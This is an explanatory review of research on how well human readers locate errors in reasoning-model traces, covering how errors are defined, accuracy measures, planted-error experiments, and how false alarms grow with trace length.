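# Can human readers find errors in long reasoning-model traces?

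## Reasoning traces and what it means to find an error in one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. *Thinking*, a 2026 page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the company's model restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI tells developers that one problem may take anywhere from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands. A person checking a trace of 40,000 tokens has about 30,000 words to read, the length of a short novel.

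A worked solution in a textbook differs from a reasoning trace because its author knew where the argument was going and left out whatever failed. For text like that, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the rule that a chain of steps is correct if and only if every step is correct. The rule stops working once the writer can go back and repair something, and reasoning models go back often. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 traces and found that models check a recent step in mid-argument about 19 times per trace and recheck a finished answer about six times.

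People read traces mostly to decide how far to trust an answer. Google advises developers to study the model's summarized thoughts when a response is not what they expected. In a survey of nine users by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), reported in *When the Chain Breaks*, eight reviewed traces sometimes or often, though the researchers had picked people who already knew these models well. People also read traces for safety, because a model might reach an acceptable result by unacceptable means, and only the reasoning would show it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, use physics mistakes as a stand-in for that problem because experts can settle where a derivation goes wrong.

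How much of the trace a customer can read depends on the company. As of November 2026, OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request. Anthropic also returns only summaries, and its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, send no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. Google's developer interface also returns summaries. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the whole trace with the answer, and Chen and colleagues listed Qwen and Mistral as doing the same in March 2026. A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries, so a summary may omit a mistake in the trace or add a new one.

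### Steps and sections

Here is an invented trace, far shorter than a real one. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5.

1. There are 33 multiples of 3, since 3 × 33 = 99.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5, since 5 × 20 = 100.
3. So the answer is 33 + 20 = 53.
4. Wait, that counts numbers like 15 and 30 twice.
5. The overlap is the multiples of 15, and there are 7 of them up to 100.
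6. 53 − 7 = 46.
7. Let me test the method on the numbers from 1 to 15.
8. That gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and listing them by hand also gives 7.
9. The answer is 46.

The right answer is 47, because there are only six multiples of 15 up to 100.

Each numbered line is a step, which is a unit that a reader can judge right or wrong, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. A section is a group of consecutive steps that deal with one sub-task. Steps 1 to 3 make a first count, steps 4 to 6 correct it for double counting, and steps 7 to 9 test the method and report the result.

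Real traces do not come with numbered steps, and researchers divide them differently. Chen and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, then set aside those that make no checkable claim, such as step 7 above. Lee and colleagues split a sentence in two when its halves serve different purposes, such as stating a value and introducing a check. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *PROCESSBENCH*, a collection of 3,400 model-written mathematics solutions in which experts marked the errors. They first divided the solutions at blank lines, but this broke some into fragments and left others in long blocks, so they had a language model redraw the boundaries. The solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps depending on the source of the problems.

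In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied traces averaging 4,418 tokens. They judged that there were too many steps for people to label one by one, so they grouped the steps into sections. The choice of unit affects how to interpret a score, because a blind guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer units to choose from. In the nine-step trace above, a blind guess at the faulty step succeeds one time in nine, and a guess at the faulty section succeeds much more often. One model in the study by Lee and colleagues averaged about 456 units per trace on competition mathematics, so a blind guess there would rarely succeed.

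### Which error is the first one?

Steps 3 and 5 of the invented trace are both false, but only step 3 is later corrected, in step 4. Whether the first error is step 3 or step 5 depends on whether a corrected mistake counts as an error.

Yeadon and colleagues would pick step 3. They define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, about the physics or mathematics, or about the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an idea and dropping it does not count as an error if the attempt contains no false claim. If step 3 had read "adding these gives 53, though some numbers may appear twice", it would contain no false claim, and the first error would be step 5. In their pilot study, exploratory reasoning of this sort was the largest source of disagreement when the annotators discussed their labels.

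If readers report only the earliest false step, nobody has to judge the steps after it. Step 6, for example, subtracts correctly, but from a count that needed a different correction. Zheng and colleagues ask for the earliest error because the status of such steps is debatable. Little is lost in a short solution without repairs, but in a long trace the earliest false step may be harmless. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models do not use most of their erroneous steps in deriving the final answer. A reader who skips step 3 as already repaired and reports step 5 has found the mistake that made the answer wrong, but a score based on the earliest false step still marks that reader wrong.

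In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) label every step instead. Under their rules, a step that builds on a mistake is wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. Steps 3, 5, 6 and 9 would then be wrong and step 4 right. They also showed that the issue affects automated scoring. They tested three process reward models, which are programs trained to score each step of a solution for correctness, on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The best model accepted 98% of the solutions with no mistakes and 88% of those in which the writer had made a mistake and repaired it. The weakest accepted 79% and 27%.

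A reader also can't take the word "wait" as proof that the model fixed a mistake. *FoE* (2026) sorts what models do after a mistake into true corrections, refusals to correct and fake corrections. Step 4 is a true correction, but it leads directly to a new error.

Studies also disagree on whether a gap in reasoning is an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not call a plausible claim false merely because its support is incomplete. The two projects' error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

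### Detecting, locating and explaining

Error detection means judging correctly that a trace contains a mistake. Error localization means pointing to the step where the mistake is. Explaining the error also requires saying what went wrong at that step, for example dividing 100 by 15, getting 6.67 and rounding up.

A reader who knows the answer is 47 can detect the error in the invented trace from its last line. Errors are harder to detect when the final answer is right. Suppose step 1 had claimed 34 multiples of 3. The trace would then run 34 + 20 − 7 = 47, and the two mistakes would cancel to give the right answer. On hard problems, solutions often reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad set. Models from 2024 or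 earlier wrote all of these solutions. With newer models and difficult physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such cases among 154 right answers, or about 16%.

The same study shows that a test of whether readers can check a trace's reasoning can easily end up measuring whether they can check its answer. The readers were eight language models, not people. Giving them the correct answer raised the share of flawed traces they caught by 30 percentage points when the trace ended in a wrong answer. There was no evidence that it helped when the reasoning was flawed but the final answer was right.

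Locating an error is harder than detecting one, even for specialists, partly because readers often notice an error only after the step where it was made. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step that introduced an error from the later one that exposes it. A reader who first becomes suspicious at step 6, for example, has to work back to step 5. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators scored 18 numbered solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. The researchers had asked for those solutions to be laid out step by step, and there is no reason to expect better agreement on a rambling trace of several thousand tokens.

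Some studies record the explanation of an error separately from its location. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which examined models predicting what a piece of code will do, noted the statement where the reasoning first departed from the program's real behaviour and, separately, why the trace as a whole failed. Software also differs in whether it explains errors. A process reward model gives scores without reasons. A critic model is a language model that reads a solution and reports its errors in words. A formal proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so someone must first write the argument in the checker's own language.

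To score any reader, human or software, researchers need a reference label, the judgement they treat as the truth. One way to get one is to plant an error in the trace. The researchers then know exactly where the error is, but the surrounding text must not give it away. The reviewers for *ReasoningLens* (2026) kept a planted error only if it fitted the notation and flow of the surrounding trace and a reader could identify it from the trace alone. Even then, as Yeadon and colleagues point out, it may not resemble the errors that models actually make. Natural errors, which the model made unprompted, avoid this problem, but experts have to find them first, and experts disagree. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 right answers with faulty reasoning.

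### Measuring a reader's accuracy

In the formulas below, "reporting" a trace means saying that it contains an error, and "clearing" it means saying that it does not.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity | flawed traces the reader reports ÷ all flawed traces |
| False-alarm rate | correct traces the reader reports ÷ all correct traces |
| Localization accuracy | flawed traces where the reader names the right step ÷ all flawed traces |
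| Precision | flawed traces the reader reports ÷ all traces the reader reports |
| F1 from precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |
| F1 from two accuracies | 2 × L × C ÷ (L + C), where L is localization accuracy and C is the share of correct traces the reader clears |

A false alarm can also concern a single step or section, in which case the same formulas apply with "step" or "section" in place of "trace". The two F1 scores measure different things. He et al. compute theirs from precision and recall over the sections of each trace, then average across traces. Zheng et al. take the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. On Zheng et al.'s measure, a reader who locates 66% of errors and accepts 80% of correct traces scores 2 × 0.66 × 0.80 ÷ (0.66 + 0.80), or about 0.72.

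F1, the harmonic mean of a reader's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, is low if either accuracy is low. A reader who marks every solution correct has perfect accuracy on correct solutions, none on flawed ones, and an F1 of zero. Yeadon and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the plain average of the share of flawed traces caught and the share of correct traces cleared, which would give that reader 0.5, the expected score from tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy gives no credit for naming the right step, so they report localization separately.

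None of these figures except precision, and the F1 built on it, depends on how common errors are. Precision depends on it heavily. Take a reader who detects 66% of flawed traces and raises false alarms on 20% of correct ones, and suppose that one trace in ten is flawed. Out of 1,000 traces, 100 are flawed and the reader reports 66 of them. The other 900 are correct and the reader reports 180 of those. That makes 246 alarms, of which 66, or about 27%, are right. In general, with p for the share of traces that are flawed, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

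precision = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F).

If only one trace in a hundred is flawed, the same reader's alarms are right about 3% of the time.

Test collections usually contain many more errors than that. About 65% of the solutions in *PROCESSBENCH* are flawed, because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers and then found further errors behind the right ones. On that mix, 86% of the traces our reader flags would be flawed, with no change in the reader's skill. In the one-in-ten case, the reader clears 754 traces, of which 34 are flawed, so a cleared trace still has a 4.5% chance of containing an error, down from 10% before anyone read it.

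## Experiments with errors planted in short traces

In two recent experiments, researchers planted errors in step-by-step solutions of the kind language models write and asked people to find them. Readers of ordinary text identified about 66% of the wrong steps in the first experiment and 95.5% in the second. The solutions were short, with four to seven steps in the first and an average of just under four in the second.

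### Ten school problems, nine of them solved wrongly

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether redesigned displays help people check a model's reasoning better than ordinary text does. Their problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so its area is 50 square feet.

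The flawed solutions came from an existing dataset that sorts errors into nine types: arithmetic slips, miscounts, wrong values taken from the problem, faulty unit conversions, wrong operations, wrong formulas, contradictory steps, invented facts and missing steps. Zhou and colleagues drew 50 solutions with each type of error and added 50 correct ones. They chose solutions of four to seven steps because errors in shorter ones might be trivial to find and longer ones might overburden the participants.

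The participants were students at two US universities who had completed at least one mathematics course beyond high school. The researchers recruited 129 and dropped four whose completion times were unusually short or long. They assigned participants at random to one of four displays, which left about 31 readers of plain text. Each participant judged ten solutions with no time limit. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error. Anyone who called a solution incorrect also had to type which step was wrong.

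Readers of plain text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and identified 66.1% of the wrong steps. They took 64.7 seconds per solution on average. Readers of the redesigned displays gave the right verdict between 80.6% and 85.6% of the time.

The 73.5% is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A participant who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any of the four displays. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but they thought the 18 solutions needed for a balanced set would tire participants.

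The average score still gives a rough range for how many flawed solutions the plain-text readers caught. Each reader judged nine flawed solutions and one correct one, and on average got 7.35 of the ten verdicts right. They therefore caught between 6.35 of the nine flawed solutions (71%), if all of them recognized the correct one, and 7.35 (82%), if none did. That means they accepted between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because each reader saw only one correct solution and the paper's text gives no separate figure for those.

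The imbalance affects the localization result less, since calling every solution wrong does not help a participant name the right step. A blind guess among four to seven steps succeeds between 14% and 25% of the time, far below 66.1%. However, Zhou and colleagues asked for a step only when a participant had rejected the solution, and they do not make clear whether the 66.1% is a share of all flawed solutions, the usual measure of localization accuracy, or only of the flawed solutions that participants rejected. If it is the latter, readers located the error in just 47% to 54% of all the flawed solutions they saw.

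The statistics also appear to contain a copying mistake. Zhou and colleagues compared the displays using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and computes a number, H, that is larger when the groups' ranks differ more. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, localization and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably wrong. The averages for plain text do not depend on H and could still be right. The comparisons between displays are less certain, especially for time, where the researchers report a significant overall difference but no significant difference between any two displays.

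An appendix shows the verdicts for each type of error only in a chart. The one result stated in its text is that the choice of display made no significant difference for any of the nine types. This is unsurprising, because each participant saw only one solution of each type. The plain-text result for unit conversions, for example, depends on about 31 judgments. With so few, a true rate of 75% could easily appear as anywhere from 60% to 90%, so the experiment is too small to rank the nine types by difficulty.

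### One problem in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for writing out a solution. They recruited students through announcements in university classes, and 50 of the 64 who began finished in time for the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the traces, which averaged 3.8 steps. The problems were arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and questions that require combining facts from supplied documents. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats.

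For the error task, the researchers made 42 flawed traces from nine of these problems. Each trace had one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, which the researchers checked by hand. Participants had to pick the faulty step from a list that also included "no error" and "I cannot determine".

The plain chain of thought, which GPT-5 wrote when told to think step by step, is the format closest to ordinary model output. In the planned format, GPT-5 stated a plan and then carried it out. In the subproblem format, it split the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. In the template format, it applied a general method retrieved from a library. In the direct format, it answered without being prompted to reason. The voting format used several separate chains and the answer most of them reached.

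The table below shows Lim and colleagues' results. The two middle columns differ because the published localization figures leave out every flawed trace for which the reader named no step.

| Format | Right step, among flawed traces where the reader named a step | Right step, among all flawed traces | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
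| Subproblems | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73.1%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Voting | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 30 of 46 (65.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 15 of 26 (57.7%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The plain chain has the best result in every column, but there are very few observations. For 21 successes in 24 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%. For two false alarms in 26, it runs from about 2% to 24%, so the true rate could be as high as the 20.8% for subproblems. Lim and colleagues point out that the false-alarm rate for subproblems is about 2.7 times that for the plain chain, but the difference is three false alarms.

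The number of different texts is smaller still. For the document questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats. Every flawed plain chain therefore came from one of six arithmetic or logic problems, so one unusually easy problem could have raised the score noticeably. This restriction also gave readers of the subproblem and template formats a different mix of errors from everyone else.

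A more serious weakness is that each participant did the error task on a single problem, which appeared in all six formats in random order. Only some versions contained an error. Most participants had already read at least one other solution to the same problem by the time they reached the plain chain. When two versions conflict, at least one must be wrong, and a reader can notice that without checking any reasoning.

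The detection results are consistent with such comparisons. Participants flagged between 92% and 96% of the flawed traces in every format, including 25 of 26 in the direct format. When they named a faulty step in a plain chain, they nearly always said that it affected the final answer. If the planted errors did change the answers, a reader who remembered the answer from an earlier version had a strong clue. The problems may also have been easy. Lim and colleagues had no group that saw only one version, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

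Readers who know that an answer is wrong must still find the faulty step, and here the formats did differ. Readers of the plain chain identified the step correctly in 21 of 22 attempts, against 12 of 21 for the planned format, a gap that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the traces also differed in length, wording and detail, so the format itself may not be the cause. Finding the step was also easier than describing the mistake. Of the 21 readers who located the error in a plain chain, only ten then chose the right description of it.

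### The formats people preferred

At the end of the session, participants said which format had been most helpful for evaluating a model's output. The planned format got 13 votes out of 50, and the plain chain and subproblems got 11 each. Sixteen people said the planned format gave them the most confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while only four said so of the plain chain. Yet readers of the planned format had correctly identified the faulty step in only half of the flawed traces.

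Some of people's judgments about the formats matched their performance. Asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, they chose the plain chain most often, with 16 votes. Asked which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, they put subproblems first with 13 votes and the plain chain joint second with 10, and they did locate errors best in subproblems and the plain chain. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference and performance diverge. That holds for the planned format, but its two-vote lead is weak evidence that people prefer it to the plain chain.

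### Other experiments with flawed solutions

Neither experiment gives a dependable false-alarm rate for plain text. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about highlighting facts in model answers, provides a better one from a study of natural errors. The study used 60 right and 60 wrong responses to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with the arithmetic adapted from the same GSM8K problems that Zhou and colleagues used. Sixty-three students judged ten responses each, either with highlights or as plain text, with a limit of two minutes per response.

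With plain text, students rejected 72.2% of the wrong responses and 21.2% of the right ones, taking 62 seconds on average. Right and wrong responses were equally common in the pool, so giving the same verdict every time would have been correct only about half the time. The 72.2% falls within the range of 71% to 82% calculated above for Zhou and colleagues, so a hit rate above 70% looks credible for both planted and natural errors when problems are easy and texts are short. The 21.2% of right responses rejected is far higher than the 7.7% for plain chains in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues asked only whether the final answer was right, so their study does not measure whether readers can locate an error.

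Other recent experiments address the question less directly. *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026) showed people correct and incorrect explanations during fact-checking tasks and measured their trust and their willingness to take the model's advice. Correct explanations raised both, so participants noticed some difference in quality, but this does not show that they could find the errors. Chen and colleagues asked participants to locate errors and explain their causes, but gave each person two cases and an interactive diagnostic tool, so the results do not show what people can do with the text alone.

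### Why 66% and 95.5% can both be sound

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Lim and colleagues' result for the plain chain is 87.5% over all flawed traces, not 95.5%. If the 66.1% from Zhou and colleagues also covers all flawed solutions, the gap is about 21 percentage points, and chance could explain much of it. About 31 people judged nine flawed solutions each, so the margin of error on the 66.1% is at least five or six points either way. The interval for the 87.5% extends down to 69%.

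The tasks also differed enough that the same person could do well on one and worse on the other. Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues saw a new problem every time, while most participants in the other experiment already knew the problem when they reached the plain chain. Participants in the other experiment also had fewer steps to choose from and only two types of error to find, both traceable to a particular line. The errors in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues included missing steps, which may leave no obviously wrong line to point to.

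The 66% figure is more realistic for someone reading a single solution to an unfamiliar problem, while the higher figure may be closer for a reader who has other solutions to compare.

### What planted errors leave out

When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and can choose its type and position. They can also show other people the same trace without the error, which is usually impossible with natural errors because no matching correct version exists.

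But the edit can leave clues. Suppose a researcher changes the bathroom solution so that it converts 60 inches to 6 feet instead of 5. If the later steps stay the same, the final multiplication still uses 5, and a reader can spot the mismatch without knowing how many inches are in a foot. If the researcher carries the 6 through to the end, the answer becomes 60 square feet, and anyone who solves the problem independently will know something is wrong.

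A stricter test damages the reasoning but leaves the final answer correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) ran this test on a language model acting as judge, which could have a reason to object only if it had assessed the reasoning. The paper also tested whether the judge would accept a wrong answer because the text was consistent, by replacing the correct answer with the same wrong number throughout the solution. Giving people both kinds of solution would help separate checking the reasoning from checking the answer, which the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues cannot do.

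Researchers who plant errors also decide how hard those errors are to find. Zhou and colleagues gave their nine error types equal weight, though nothing suggests that models make them equally often. Natural errors vary greatly in how easy they are to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined model-written feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that students should notice easily from wrong explanations that sound convincing. A student will probably notice if an answer of €0.30 is marked wrong because the key says 30 cents. A beginner is much less likely to notice if the feedback treats an ordinal variable as if its categories had no order. A hit rate averaged over one mixture of errors may therefore not apply to another.

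The problems in these experiments were also easy for their readers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they gave university students problems meant for children, and say their results mainly apply to people who understand the material. Such readers can check a solution by solving the problem themselves. They cannot do this when a model works on a problem beyond their ability, which is when they most need to rely on the written reasoning.

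The participants also did not read the kind of text that a reasoning model produces while it works. Since OpenAI withholds raw reasoning, Lim and colleagues' participants read explanations that GPT-5 had written for display, each with at most one planted error. Neither experiment asked anyone to work out which of several mistakes in a long raw trace still mattered.

Length alone could change the results even if people judged each step just as well. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, would raise at least one false alarm about 8% of the time over four correct steps, which is close to the figure for plain chains. Over 100 correct steps, that would rise to 87%. Real readers might become more lenient or more careless as they go on, and experiments with four-step traces cannot show which.

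Time is also an obstacle. The plain-text readers in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues spent about 12 seconds per step. At that pace, a trace of 456 units, the average for one model that Lee and colleagues studied on competition mathematics, would take about an hour and a half. Someone with less time has to choose which steps to check, and people may not agree on that even when the trace is short. In a separate task, Lim and colleagues asked participants which step contributed most to the final answer. Agreement on plain chains was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

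## Studies of readers facing long traces

There is very little direct evidence on how well people find errors in long traces. No known experiment has asked unaided readers to search traces of several thousand tokens for errors whose locations the researchers knew. The closest one gave readers raw traces but asked only whether the final answer was right. How well people find errors must otherwise be inferred from studies of shorter texts, readers' comments about long ones, and some arithmetic.

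### Judging an answer with the raw trace in view

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basic concepts but usually could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The one R1 trace they print, for an integral, runs to several hundred words and formulas and includes several expressions of doubt about the method.

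| What readers saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Answer and raw trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 53.1% | 32.3% |

Readers with the trace caught no more wrong answers than readers without it, but they were less likely to reject right answers. Each rate comes from about 100 judgments, half of them on the same two problems. The true effect of the trace on catching wrong answers could be as large as 14 percentage points in either direction, and the drop in rejected right answers is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

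In the study by Palod and colleagues, 41.9% of the answers people accepted were wrong when they saw the trace, compared with 47.3% when they saw the answer alone. The paper calls this share false trust and concludes that traces increased it, which these figures do not support. The data better fit a milder conclusion, that the trace made people more confident in right answers but did not help them spot wrong ones.

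The 46.0% is far below the 72.2% of wrong responses that plain-text readers rejected in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Length may be part of the reason, but the problems were also much harder by design. When people said they could not solve a problem, they judged 58.9% of the answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% without it. A long trace may therefore help somewhat when readers cannot solve the problem themselves, even if readers still fail to reject most wrong answers.

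Readers judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them see how the model reached its answer. They said this of 56.5% of the traces. They accepted 86.7% of the answers that came with those traces, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When a trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right.

Readers in this experiment could reject an answer on a hunch, without pointing to a faulty step, so their accuracy at locating errors in such traces was probably well below 46%.

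### Comparing shorter and longer texts

The summaries in that experiment allow a rough check on the effect of length, because another model had cut each trace to under 250 words. Readers of the summaries rejected 49.0% of wrong answers, three percentage points more than readers of the full traces, a difference well within chance. Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because a summary can leave out the faulty step.

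In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at length more directly, but with texts of only 42 to 150 words. They showed 24 working professionals 15 items based on a standard test of critical thinking, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion written by GPT-5. One item asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. The researchers left eight responses correct. In the other seven, they made the conclusion wrong but kept the analysis above it. They then divided the responses by length into short, medium and long thirds.

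Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses (95% confidence interval 13% to 42%), 54% in medium ones (36% to 71%) and 31% in long ones (17% to 49%). These intervals are wide. Participants accepted between 72% and 81% of correct responses at every length.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that readers may find errors best in medium-length responses. But the study divided only seven flawed responses among three length groups, an average of two or three per group, so one medium-length response with an easily spotted error could have produced the peak. The researchers also used whatever lengths GPT-5 produced instead of writing short and long versions of the same response, so length may have varied with the kind of question.

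The type of error also limits how far these findings apply to long traces. A reader could find each of these errors by comparing the conclusion with the few sentences before it. Some participants did this, and one remarked that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". In a trace of 4,000 tokens, two contradictory statements may be 2,000 words apart.

### How false alarms accumulate

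Length should cause trouble even for a reader whose skill never changes. Suppose a reader wrongly objects to a fraction f of correct steps, and each judgment is independent of the others. The chance of clearing a correct trace of n steps is then

(1 − f)ⁿ.

A reader with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would accept a correct five-step trace 95% of the time and a correct hundred-step trace 37% of the time. Lim and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on short traces that work out to roughly 2% to 6% per step, so even 1% is optimistic.

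Now suppose the trace contains one error, and the reader has a probability h of noticing it on reaching that step. The reader fails to report the trace only by missing the error and also raising no false alarm on the other steps. The chance of reporting it is therefore

1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

Finally, suppose the reader works from the beginning and stops at the first objection. If the error is equally likely to be at any step, the chance that the objection lands on it is

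h × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] ÷ (n × f).

The table below uses f = 1% and h = 66%, the share of wrong steps that plain-text readers identified in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The last row uses the average length, in units, that Lee and colleagues found for one model on competition mathematics. The last column assumes that half of all traces are flawed.

| Steps | Correct traces cleared | Flawed traces reported | First objection is to the real error | Alarms that are right |
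|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 67% | 65% | 93% |
| 20 | 82% | 72% | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 37% | 87% | 42% | 58% |
| 456 | 1% | over 99% | 14% | 50% |

The reader reports a larger share of flawed traces as length increases, but the extra reports come from objections to correct steps. At 456 steps the reader flags nearly every trace, and a flag is no better than a coin toss at showing whether a trace contains an error.

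A reader could respond by objecting only when more certain. To clear 95% of correct hundred-step traces without a false alarm, the reader would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one step in 100 to about one in 2,000. The reader would then also miss more real errors, and signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, predicts how many. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the suspicion a step arouses varies along a bell curve, that wrong steps have the same curve shifted upward, and that the reader objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. If the distance between the curves stays the same, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to one in 2,000 steps lowers the chance of noticing a real error from 66% to about 29%.

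A reader of constant skill must accept either many false alarms or many missed errors, and both options get worse as the trace gets longer. The reader can avoid this only by judging each step more accurately, for instance by working it out on paper, but few readers of a long trace have time for that.

### Linked mistakes and repairs

These formulas treat the steps as unrelated, but steps in real traces are related, sometimes in ways that help the reader. Someone who misunderstands a definition may object to every later step that uses it, so false alarms can come in runs. At a rate of 1% per step, a reader raises an average of one false alarm per hundred-step trace. If false alarms always came in runs of five, the reader would clear about 82% of correct traces instead of 37%, because the same number of false alarms would fall on fewer traces.

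Chen and colleagues tested automatic error detection on 13 of the long traces that He and colleagues had collected. They split the traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace, of which 1,171 made a checkable claim. Ten annotators with graduate training labelled the checkable sentences, marking errors even where the model later corrected them. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, and one of the researchers made the final decision.

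The table shows how three methods, all using GPT-5, did against those labels. The figures are averages over the 13 traces.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| Prompt adapted from one for judging whole sections | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Chen and colleagues' system, ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |

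With the best prompt, GPT-5 found about two thirds of the errors, but more than half of the errors it reported were false alarms. With a different prompt, its F1 score was a tenth as high, so these scores depend on the prompt as much as on the model. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

ReasonDiag looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. When it finds an error in a step, it also flags the steps that depend on it, which produced 44% of its false alarms. In one trace, it wrongly rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers and then flagged a run of 18 steps. A reader who notices that such flags all stem from one misjudgment can dismiss them together.

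Chen and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed before discussion. Several people and an adjudicator produced the labelled set, so it does not show how many errors one of those people would have found alone.

Repairs also make the calculation less accurate, because the formulas count a trace as flawed even if the model later corrected its only mistake. In a trace with many repairs, the reader has to remember each suspected error until the model either fixes it or builds on it.

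Repairs and rechecks also give a reader more than one chance to notice an error. One of Chen and colleagues' participants, a mathematics undergraduate, examined a 97-step trace in which the model had made a borrowing mistake during a subtraction. The mistake led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and the model kept going back to adjust earlier digits. A digit of 10 is easier to spot than a failure to borrow. But the undergraduate could follow ReasonDiag's coloured links from there back to the source, while a reader of the plain text would have had to find the source without them.

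### Keeping track of what depends on what

To judge a step, a reader often has to remember an earlier one. Any two steps can contradict each other, and the number of pairs grows from 10 in a five-step trace to 4,950 in a hundred-step trace. Readers need some idea of which earlier steps matter, though they don't need to compare every pair. If working that out gets harder as traces get longer, skill per step will fall, and the table above overestimates how well readers do on long traces.

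Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who said that finding errors gets harder in long traces. The users had to understand a trace that contained errors, identify the wrong steps and work out the causes. Four could not connect premises to conclusions once the model began to branch and correct itself. One complained of abrupt jumps between statements. They also concentrated on different parts of the trace. One looked first at whether the plan was reasonable, another at key assumptions and results, and a third at places where the model repeated itself. Readers with different habits would probably catch different errors, but Chen and colleagues did not score anyone's answers.

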